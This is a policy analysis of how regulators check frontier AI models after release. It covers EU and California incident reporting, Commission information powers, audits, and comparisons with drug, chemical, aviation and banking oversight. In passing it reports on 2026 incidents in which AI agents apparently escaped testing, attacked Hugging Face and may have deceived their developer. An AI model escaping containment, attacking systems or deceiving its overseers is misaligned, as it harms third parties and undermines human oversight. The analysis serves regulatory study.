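The incident reporting form under California's SB 53 covers the date, why the incident qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but the law does not require it to.

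Small changes to the scenario would make the laws differ more. If the agent had copied patient records and hurt nobody, the EU report would still be due on 6 March, because a serious cyberattack is enough to require one. In California, the developer would probably not have to report, unless the agent had also deceived the developer or caused enormous damage. If the agent had irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation, and the hospital counted as critical infrastructure, the EU deadline would be 3 March.

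The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the case in which nobody is hurt. Whether it had to be reported under SB 53 would depend partly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test they were taking had been designed to provoke deception. A narrow definition of a reportable incident saves a small agency from having to process many minor reports, but it may also prevent the agency from learning about incidents that warn of worse ones.

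Under SB 53, a model can cause a reportable incident even if its developer has never deployed it, which is why the reporting form mentions internal use. The EU code also covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. Incident reporting therefore partly avoids the difficulty of defining market access.

Developers can report only what they have recorded. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the developer learns of the harm. The Commission therefore expects developers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong. Under the code, they must keep incident records for at least five years.

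### Reports on a schedule

A signatory to the code must update the model report it sends the AI Office around release when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. This can happen without an incident, for example through a new tool, a change in how customers use the model, a near miss, or a better testing method that casts doubt on the original results. The signatory must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and include a log of what it changed and why.

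A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months after their release. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

This schedule has a gap. Once a new model becomes the developer's most capable, the developer no longer has to report every six months on the older one, even though the older one may still have millions of users. It has to update its report on the older model only when it notices a reason to. The developer also has some influence over when its deadline for sending an update starts, because the five business days run from a "confirmed" update, and an update counts as confirmed only once the company's own managers have approved it.

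California's periodic reports summarize the risk from developers' internal use of their models. Large developers usually send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. If staff begin using a new model on 10 January and the next report is due on 31 March, the state may not learn of this for 80 days. Only employees of the office with a specific need to know may read the reports.

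The developer must describe in its safety framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But it must report only a summary of an assessment, not the test logs behind it.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to seek information that developers have not volunteered. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that officials would normally use in sequence:

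1. *Requesting information (Article 91).* The Commission can demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance.
2. *Evaluating the model (Article 92).* If that information is insufficient, or the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
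3. *Requiring measures (Article 93).* The Commission can order a developer to comply or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Before demanding access or requiring measures, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is a useful way to make voluntary promises enforceable.

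A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, gave a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing a request.

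The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the Commission's first tool of choice, with the formal powers reserved for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office first used its powers to request information in late August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. One required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the informal dialogues, and asked about that summary and copyright. The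 recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Lawyers describe these requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that their title was "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The binding reading seems stronger because Article 91 lets the Commission *require* information from model developers, but a reluctant company could cite the title to argue that it need not answer.

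Virkkunen said that on 6 November the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests for information about the summer's incidents, ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe and which models were involved. It also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

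The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or perhaps January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

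Any proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market.

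On the official's reading, the duties begin with the escape, so it is hard to say that the developer broke them by isolating the test badly the day before. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That would fit the duties on systemic risk better, but it would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. The code's references to the entire lifecycle give the Commission only limited support, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

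The power to evaluate models may matter more in the long run than the power to send developers questions. Earlier in 2026, European officials depended on developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered them its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. Article 92 lets officials evaluate models without waiting for developers to offer access, but they still need somewhere safe to run a model that can find weaknesses in other computers. By September, the Commission was working on its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

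### Audits, whistleblowers and evaluators inside companies

Some checks after release rely on people outside the regulator. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers from 2028. An annual audit can show whether staff follow the safety framework throughout the year, including after the attention around a launch has faded. But if an auditor reports on 2028 in early 2029, several of the models it examined may already be obsolete, so the regulator would learn more about the company than about its current models.

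California has approached audits by focusing on who performs them. SB 813 concerns independent verifiers, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps a regulator identify auditors, but it does not by itself require developers to hire one.

California's SB 53, which is already in force, prohibits frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting certain concerns, and from retaliating against those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person in the company who can investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who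 wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

The EU's AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Those companies have a legal right to complain that a developer has broken the Act, and Mondaq expects a well-supported complaint to give the office grounds for an inquiry. They are well placed to notice problems because they see how a model behaves with their own customers and may find that it has suddenly changed.

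Anthropic and OpenAI's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside their companies is voluntary, but California's SB 53 offers a way to make it legally binding. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If Anthropic put a firm commitment to embedded evaluators in its framework, it would break the law by dismissing them without first changing the framework. The company could still withdraw the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

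The White House accord's promise of outside auditors is also voluntary. The next table separates checks that bind developers from those that depend on their cooperation.

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident reports | Yes; the code adds the fixed deadlines for signatories | In use; OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents |
| EU updates to the model report | Signatories have committed to them | Applies to signatories |
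| SB 53 incident reports and internal-use summaries | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act incident reports | Yes | Begin in January 2027 |
| EU information requests | Yes, on Mondaq's reading | In use since August 2026 |
| EU evaluations and restrictions | Yes | Powers in force; OpenAI and Anthropic have so far received only requests |
| Illinois audits | Yes, under SB 315 | Begin in 2028 |
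| SB 813 and AB 1405 | They organise outside verification and auditing | Passed |
| SB 53 whistleblower protection | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Pledged in September 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Auditors due by the end of 2026 |

### Whether later checks are the lighter option

Checks after release are lighter for a developer because it can sell its model while officials read the paperwork. It also writes most incident reports only if something has gone wrong. The total burden can still be considerable. The Rotterdam incident required seven submissions in just over four months, and the developer would have had to monitor its models even without an incident.

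Checks after release are harder for the regulator. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. They warn that such proposals can fail when government lacks the expertise to carry them out. An incident report about an AI agent might contain thousands of lines of activity, and an official who cannot follow them has to accept the developer's account of the cause.

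In May 2026, Christoph called the AI Office significantly underresourced, particularly the small unit that oversees models with systemic risk. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office's remit has since grown to include AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. The office has a scientific panel of 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser, but outside advisers do not replace full-time staff who can read logs and run tests. In November, three civil society organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, because regulators still rely on self-declarations to apply the most demanding duties.

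According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties. A disaster agency knows how to respond to emergencies, but it also needs people who can judge whether a developer has understood why its model failed. ETO found that many telecoms regulators put their effort into licensing and had weak surveillance. Regulators that skip licensing can put that effort into surveillance, but only if they have hired people to do it.

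Regulators also need a way to learn of incidents that developers do not report. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident has no effect if the developer does not look for incidents. The code addresses this by requiring signatories to review sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to help users and other companies report problems.

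Regulators can also compare developers' incident reports. Suppose four similar companies each report about three incidents a year and a fifth reports none. If the fifth had incidents at the same rate, and they occurred independently, the chance of a year without any would be only about 5%, so regulators would have good reason to ask it questions. If the others reported one a year on average, the chance would be about 37%, and the lack of reports would be only weak evidence that the fifth company was leaving incidents out.

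Comparing developers' incident reports is almost useless under SB 53, because its narrow definition covers incidents that should be extremely rare. Near misses are more frequent, so counting them would make it easier to spot a developer that isn't reporting. The EU code treats a near miss as a possible reason to update the model report but sets no separate deadline for reporting one. A regulator could also require each developer to confirm every quarter that it has had no reportable incident. Officials would notice a missing confirmation, and a developer would have to make a false statement to conceal an incident.

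Finally, regulators have to impose sanctions while they can still prevent harm. The agents' attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the Commission received the answers to its follow-up questions on 24 November, 134 days later. The enforcement powers did not exist until August, which explains part of this delay. But experience with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does not suggest that fines will come quickly. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and later against other platforms, yet none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

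The prospect of a late fine can still make a developer more careful if the fine is large enough. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large frontier developer. Such a company might find it cheaper to pay one fine than to delay a launch by a day, although several violations and bad publicity would add to the cost.

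A restriction can take effect much faster than a fine, as the US measures against Fable showed. The Commission can also restrict a model, but doing so could take months if officials first request information, evaluate the model and negotiate commitments.

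## What medicine, chemicals, aviation and banking require

Regulators of drugs, chemicals, aircraft and banks also depend on facts that only companies hold. They have had decades to work out which ones they need before a company enters the market and which can wait. Regulators in all four sectors check companies before and after entry, but each check before entry works because of a feature of the product or company that frontier models often lack.

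### Medicine

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937, one company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, but not its toxicity, and shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, compares AI regulation today with drug regulation just before this disaster.

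The law that followed gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject a new drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could sell it. In 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative. She repeatedly found the file incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, with 17 cases in the United States. Restarting the review period kept a dangerous drug off the market, though it can also delay harmless products. In 1962, Congress gave the agency 180 days, required companies to prove that a drug works, and ended approval by default.

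Today a company has to produce its evidence in stages:

1. Laboratory and animal tests show whether the drug is safe enough to give to people.
2. A trial with 20 to 100 people looks for a safe dose.
3. A trial with up to several hundred patients looks for benefits and common side effects.
4. Large trials, usually with several hundred to 3,000 patients, compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

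FDA experts then take 6 to 10 months to decide. They approve the drug for a stated use, meaning a particular illness, dose and group of patients. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company may not advertise it for them.

After approval, the company must report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days. It also sends reports every three months for the first three years and then yearly. These reports are necessary because even a large trial misses rare effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the company can be 95% confident only that the reaction affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 people has a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial, but would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug. Some effects also take time to appear. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004,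 five years after approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

This division works because a trial predicts fairly well what will happen later. Every tablet contains the same molecule, and the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug. A frontier model's early tests don't predict its later behaviour nearly as well. Unlike a drug, a model also faces attackers who study its safeguards to find out how to defeat them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure than about the outcome of a clinical trial.

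The regulator's control over how companies test is one part of the system that could still transfer to AI. Drug companies usually pay for and run their own trials, so Hatheway (2026) overstates the case for medicine in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* by writing that other high-stakes industries do not rely on companies to evaluate their own risks. But drug companies run their trials under FDA rules and have to hand over the full results. An AI regulator could likewise agree on a test plan with the developer before anyone knew the results.

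The other part is the gradual increase in the number of people exposed. A developer could offer a hosted model to 1,000 customers, then 100,000, then everyone, and look for failures at each step. It would have an advantage over a drug company, which cannot watch its patients, because it can log how customers use the model. But an attacker could wait until the wide release to misuse the model, and staging achieves nothing once the developer has published the weights.

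### Carpenter and Ezell on approval for frontier models

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether the FDA model would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's approach would work poorly for frontier AI, for four reasons.

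The FDA approves a molecule at a certain dose for a certain illness. A frontier model can't be defined as precisely, because developers and customers keep changing it. If every change needs a new approval, the regulator will receive more applications than it can review. If no change does, the model on the market may soon have little in common with the one that was approved.

*Certified Safe* proposes a regulator that would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which a developer may offer the model, much as a drug's label states its approved use. This could work for a hosted model, since the developer can enforce the conditions, but not for published weights, which anyone can modify.

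Carpenter and Ezell's next objection concerns Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put into probabilities. A drug trial lets officials estimate how often a side effect occurs and weigh it against the benefit. For the worst harms from AI, experts cannot agree on what might happen, let alone how likely it is. The break-even test has the same problem with extreme harms. An official who cannot tell whether the chance of a disaster is closer to one in a million or one in 100 has no sound basis for approving or refusing a system.

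This is a strong objection to a licence that depends on an estimate of total risk, but a weaker one to requiring the tests themselves. A regulator can measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack even if it cannot calculate the chance that somebody will carry out a real one. It could also limit the measured ability without estimating that chance, though choosing the limit would then be largely a political judgement.

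The third problem is that AI risks can be transmissible. A drug trial on volunteers captures most of the danger because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. A model can harm people who have never used it, such as the future victims of a cyberattack, whom no trial can enrol. The danger can also spread if thieves copy the model's weights. Because theft can happen before approval, *Certified Safe* would require permission before training as well as before release.

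Finally, many actors share responsibility for a model over its lifetime. One company may train it, another fine-tune it and a third sell the product. A drug regulator can hold one manufacturer to the terms of an approval, but an AI regulator might approve the developer's tests and then find that another company has removed the safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the number of firms could become "so large as to defy manageability".

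*Certified Safe* considers this last worry minor, because so few companies can afford to train a model above a high compute threshold. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the abilities then expected from 10^26 operations. But according to a projection the paper cites, the same abilities would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would then have to either let such models through unexamined or review far more companies.

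Carpenter and Ezell see a benefit in requiring approval, despite its problems. They point out that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for a launch than the company would, which gives the company a reason to test more and follow the practices the regulator specifies, even before officials review anything. They also expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems. A government might begin with reporting duties, find out which test results predict harm, and only then make market access depend on those results.

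That order seems sensible while safety tests are still immature. Its weakness is that regulators may learn from a disaster which tests matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after serious incidents, and the history of drug law fits this pattern.

### Chemicals

Companies in both the European Union and the United States must contact a regulator before they make a new chemical in commercial quantities, but they have to submit very different information.

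The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 makes companies responsible for producing data. Its preamble, reproduced by reachonline.eu, states that they should also assess the risks and recommend ways to manage them. Article 5, *No data, no market*, prohibits companies from making a substance or placing it on the market until they have registered it. Companies must register from one tonne a year, and the required data depend on the quantity, according to *Registration* by the HSA, Ireland's health and safety regulator.

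Despite its strict slogan, REACH registration is a notification that requires a very large file. The European Chemicals Agency checks whether the file is complete but does not approve the substance. The company may normally start three weeks after submitting the file unless the agency objects. The agency later examines the contents of only a share of the files.

The American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, instead requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before they begin manufacturing a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, uses and health effects, but only "insofar as known or reasonably ascertainable", according to a government filing on omb.report. The law does not generally require companies to test a chemical before sending the notice, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies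 for Congress, found that most did not (GAO, 2005). The EPA therefore had to predict a new chemical's toxicity from tests of similar molecules. Under the original law, a company could begin production after 90 days unless the EPA acted.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the burden of proof matters so much. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that would keep a product off the market that would otherwise earn $50 million in profit.

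| | Company tests | Company does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Original US rule, assuming the agency does not object to an untested chemical | $43 million | $50 million |
| EU rule, under which an untested chemical may not be sold | $43 million | $0 |

Under the American rule, testing reduces the company's expected profit by $7 million, because the company has to pay for the test and may find something that ruins the product. Under the EU rule, the company can't earn anything unless it tests. It therefore produces safety data on the chemical in Europe but not in the United States.

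Since Congress changed the American law in 2016, the EPA must formally decide on the risk of each new chemical before a company may manufacture it. The agency has 90 days, which it can extend to 180, according to the American Chemistry Council, an industry association. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. The EPA handles about 500 notices and other applications a year, and companies often send more information during the review, which can force officials to redo part of their assessment (EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*).

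The reform required the EPA to decide but did not require companies to submit a standard set of test data. This partly explains the delays, though a staff shortage would have the same effect. An AI law could repeat the mistake if it created a licence before specifying which test results developers must submit.

A duty to provide data does not guarantee useful data either. The environmental law group ClientEarth argues that "no data, no market" never became a reality because the requirements left out some substances and were too vague about how people use the others.

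The European rule is workable because laboratories have accepted methods for testing, for example, whether a substance irritates skin. A law can list these tests and require more of them as the tonnage rises. For AI, training compute could replace tonnage, although it is a poorer measure of danger. However, accepted test methods exist for only some of AI's risks.

Existing AI rules differ in much the same way as the chemicals laws. The EU's code of practice requires evidence, as REACH does. California's release report summarises whatever assessments the developer has made, which makes it closer to the old American notice.

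American lawmakers are also considering who should have to prove danger. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Mehr News, relaying Reuters and Politico, describes a bill that would require developers to test their models and accept independent assessments. But the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries.

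Such a bill would require the developer to supply test data but put the burden of proof on the government. This is better than the original chemicals law, because officials would at least have test results to show a judge. They would still struggle to stop a model whose results were inconclusive.

### Aviation

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, American aviation industry leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

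The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of each aircraft model by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which safety requirements apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then makes calculations, tests parts on the ground and flies prototypes in a wide range of conditions. Once the FAA accepts the results, every aircraft of that model the manufacturer builds must match the approved design.

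After an aircraft enters the market, its manufacturer must report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of identifying them, and airlines report defects they find. The FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of a type. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also stresses that airlines, manufacturers and authorities exchange information about such events, so one company can learn from another's near miss. The AI incident reports described earlier go mainly to regulators, and rival developers may never see them.

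Early checks work in aviation partly because engineers can divide an aircraft into parts and calculate how often those parts fail. The accepted limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could test directly whether an aircraft meets that limit, since it would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. But if each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours.

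AI developers can rarely make this calculation because they don't know the failure rates of a model's parts, and two safeguards may fail together if the same trick works on both. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a model, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities and may be dangerous while still in development.

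In practice, the FAA delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. Some of the manufacturer's employees act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which argues for independent oversight of AI, gives a different account, saying that aviation rejects manufacturers' own attestations.

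### How a design change on the 737 MAX escaped review

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The most detailed account of how the aircraft passed certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but investigations by other bodies support its main findings about communication.

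The problem began with how Boeing described the software. In June 2013, employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA accepted the plan. Boeing later said it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the FAA understood how the software worked, rather than whether it had heard of MCAS.

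At first, MCAS could act only at high speed and in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the horizontal part of the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. At 8:00 on 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that also let it act at lower speeds. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot knew about it.

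The FAA's own test pilots knew of the change, according to The Columbian, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the department's inspector general that they did not (Courthouse News). An international team of aviation regulators concluded that MCAS had developed from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one (JATR, 2019). The team thought the FAA would probably have demanded a special technical review if FAA staff had understood the details. Boeing and the FAA went through such reviews for 88 other matters on the aircraft.

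In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing never gave the FAA this test result, and no rule specifically required it to. Business Jet Traveler reported that the House staff considered this a strong argument for a duty to disclose.

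In late 2016 and early 2017, the FAA delegated to Boeing the approval of two safety analyses of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control function, although it had originally planned to approve both itself. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The inspector general also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the process gave the Boeing employees who acted for the agency too little independence.

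Reports made after market entry did not prevent the second crash. A week after the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the problem, and the FAA issued a directive the next day, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing named the software on 10 November 2018, after airlines asked for more information. The aircraft kept flying until March, so the danger remained for four months after pilots and regulators knew about the software.

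An AI regulator could make each of these mistakes. California relies on large developers' own tests of whether a modification is substantial, which gives them the same incentive that Boeing had to call a new function an extension of an old one. A better rule would list changes that a developer must always report, such as access to new tools, weaker safeguards or more freedom to act without human approval. Congress took a similar approach to aviation in December 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight without a pilot's command.

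A regulator should also require developers to hand over unfavourable test results, even those the developers consider irrelevant. It needs one official who sees every change to a model and reports it to the people who approved the earlier version, because Boeing's redesign shows that telling just anyone at the agency is not enough. If the regulator lets a developer's own staff carry out checks, it should still assess new functions and the most dangerous failures itself.

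### Banking

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits from the public. To get one, it has to show that it has enough capital, a credible business plan, risk controls, competent managers and acceptable owners. The supervisor approves the company rather than each loan, which suits a business that makes thousands of decisions a day and can become dangerous long after it opens.

Supervision then continues for as long as the bank exists. American banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, and examiners inspect their records and interview staff. Teams of examiners work inside the largest banks year-round. They can read internal risk reports and ask a trader or manager about a figure before it appears in an official filing. If they find a weakness, they can demand a correction, restrict the bank's growth or fine it. Anderljung and colleagues note that financial regulators can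 commonly withdraw a licence too.

Most of this stays confidential, and an American bank is not allowed to publish even the overall rating its supervisor gives it. A bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which might ruin a bank that could otherwise have recovered. Confidentiality also encourages banks to speak openly with their supervisors. American law helps by letting a bank show its supervisor privileged documents, such as advice from its lawyers, without losing the right to withhold them from others.

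Bank supervision depends on supervisors acting on what they learn. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the weaknesses but had not pushed the bank hard enough to correct them. The warnings were secret, so depositors and journalists could not press for action.

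Continuous supervision suits frontier developers better than a drug trial does, because it doesn't depend on a clear definition of the product and can cover internal models, training and weight security. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices, and would limit such intensive oversight to frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit outside evaluators, who would have similar access but not regulators' legal powers.

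Placing examiners inside frontier developers is affordable because there are so few of these companies. Eight examiners in each of ten companies would cost $24 million a year if each examiner cost $300,000, more than twice the present budget of the American testing centre. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the centre (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), but to write voluntary standards and evaluate models, not to supervise companies.

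Finding examiners may be harder than paying for them. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher. Bank examiners can compare banks using common measures, such as the ratio of capital to risky assets. Examiners of AI developers would have no single figure of this kind and would have to rely much more on their own judgement.

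### Which features transfer to AI

The table applies to frontier models at the end of 2026.

| Feature | Condition it needs | Does AI meet it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: staged trials | Early results predict what happens in wider use | Partly; users and attackers behave differently from testers |
| Medicine: approval for a stated use | The seller can limit how people use the product | Partly for hosted models; no for published weights |
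| Medicine: reports of side effects | Somebody can connect a harm to the product | Partly; hosted models leave logs, while published weights may leave none |
| Chemicals: no data, no market | Accepted tests that a law can list | For some risks only |
| Aviation: calculated failure rates | Parts with known and independent failure rates | No |
| Aviation: checks by the manufacturer's staff | Staff independence, and a regulator that reviews new functions itself | No |
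| Aviation: review of design changes | A clear rule on which changes the company must report | Partly in the EU; in California, large developers set their own test |
| Banking: examiners inside the company | Legal access, skilled staff and the will to act | No; the access that developers have pledged is voluntary |
| Banking: withdrawal of a licence | A licence that the company can lose | Only for public services in China, though the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |

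## Whether the telecoms rule fits frontier model training

A telecoms company in the European Union can now start operating after sending the regulator a few facts about itself, or none at all. The argument for this light entry rule has four premises:

1. If the regulator discovers a breach late, it can correct the breach at a tolerable cost.
2. The regulator can find the companies that have entered the market and check them.
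3. The regulator can verify many obligations only once a service is running.
4. Early checks deter new companies, and the policy exists to bring in their competition.

Regulators should therefore keep information requests before entry to a minimum. That minimum can include some questions, since ETO would still have asked a mobile operator which frequencies it wanted. If a premise turns out to be false for frontier models, regulators have a reason to ask for more in advance, but that doesn't mean they should require a licence.

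### Correcting a breach after release

A regulator can order a phone company to refund customers it has overcharged. If the company's network is insecure, the regulator can order repairs and, in an emergency, stop the service. In most such cases, the harm grows slowly and ends when the breach ends.

A hosted frontier model partly fits this description. The US government quickly took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June 2026, but withdrawing a model cannot undo harm that has already occurred, such as somebody using it to develop a biological weapon.

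The premise is false for published weights. Anderljung and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted copies on several websites. Thieves can also take weights before a model is released, so even a strict check at release may come too late.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) mathematically models the value of the power to withdraw a product. In the model, an ideal regulator does not know whether a product is good or bad for society. Tests before market entry gradually raise or lower its estimate of the chance that the product is good. The regulator rejects the product if the estimate falls below one threshold, approves it if the estimate rises above a higher one, and continues testing in between. After entry, the regulator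 learns more from how the product performs and withdraws it if the estimate falls far enough.

A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why withdrawal matters. Suppose a good model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, while a bad one would cause $90 billion in harm if it stayed available. If officials could withdraw a bad model after a tenth of the harm, the loss would be $9 billion. Release has a positive expected value when the chance that the model is good exceeds

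*harm ÷ (harm + benefit)*

This is 9 ÷ 19, or about 47%, for the model that officials can withdraw, and 90 ÷ 100, or 90%, for published weights. The regulator therefore needs much more confidence, and so better evidence, before a developer publishes weights. The calculation leaves out the option of testing for longer, which could raise both figures.

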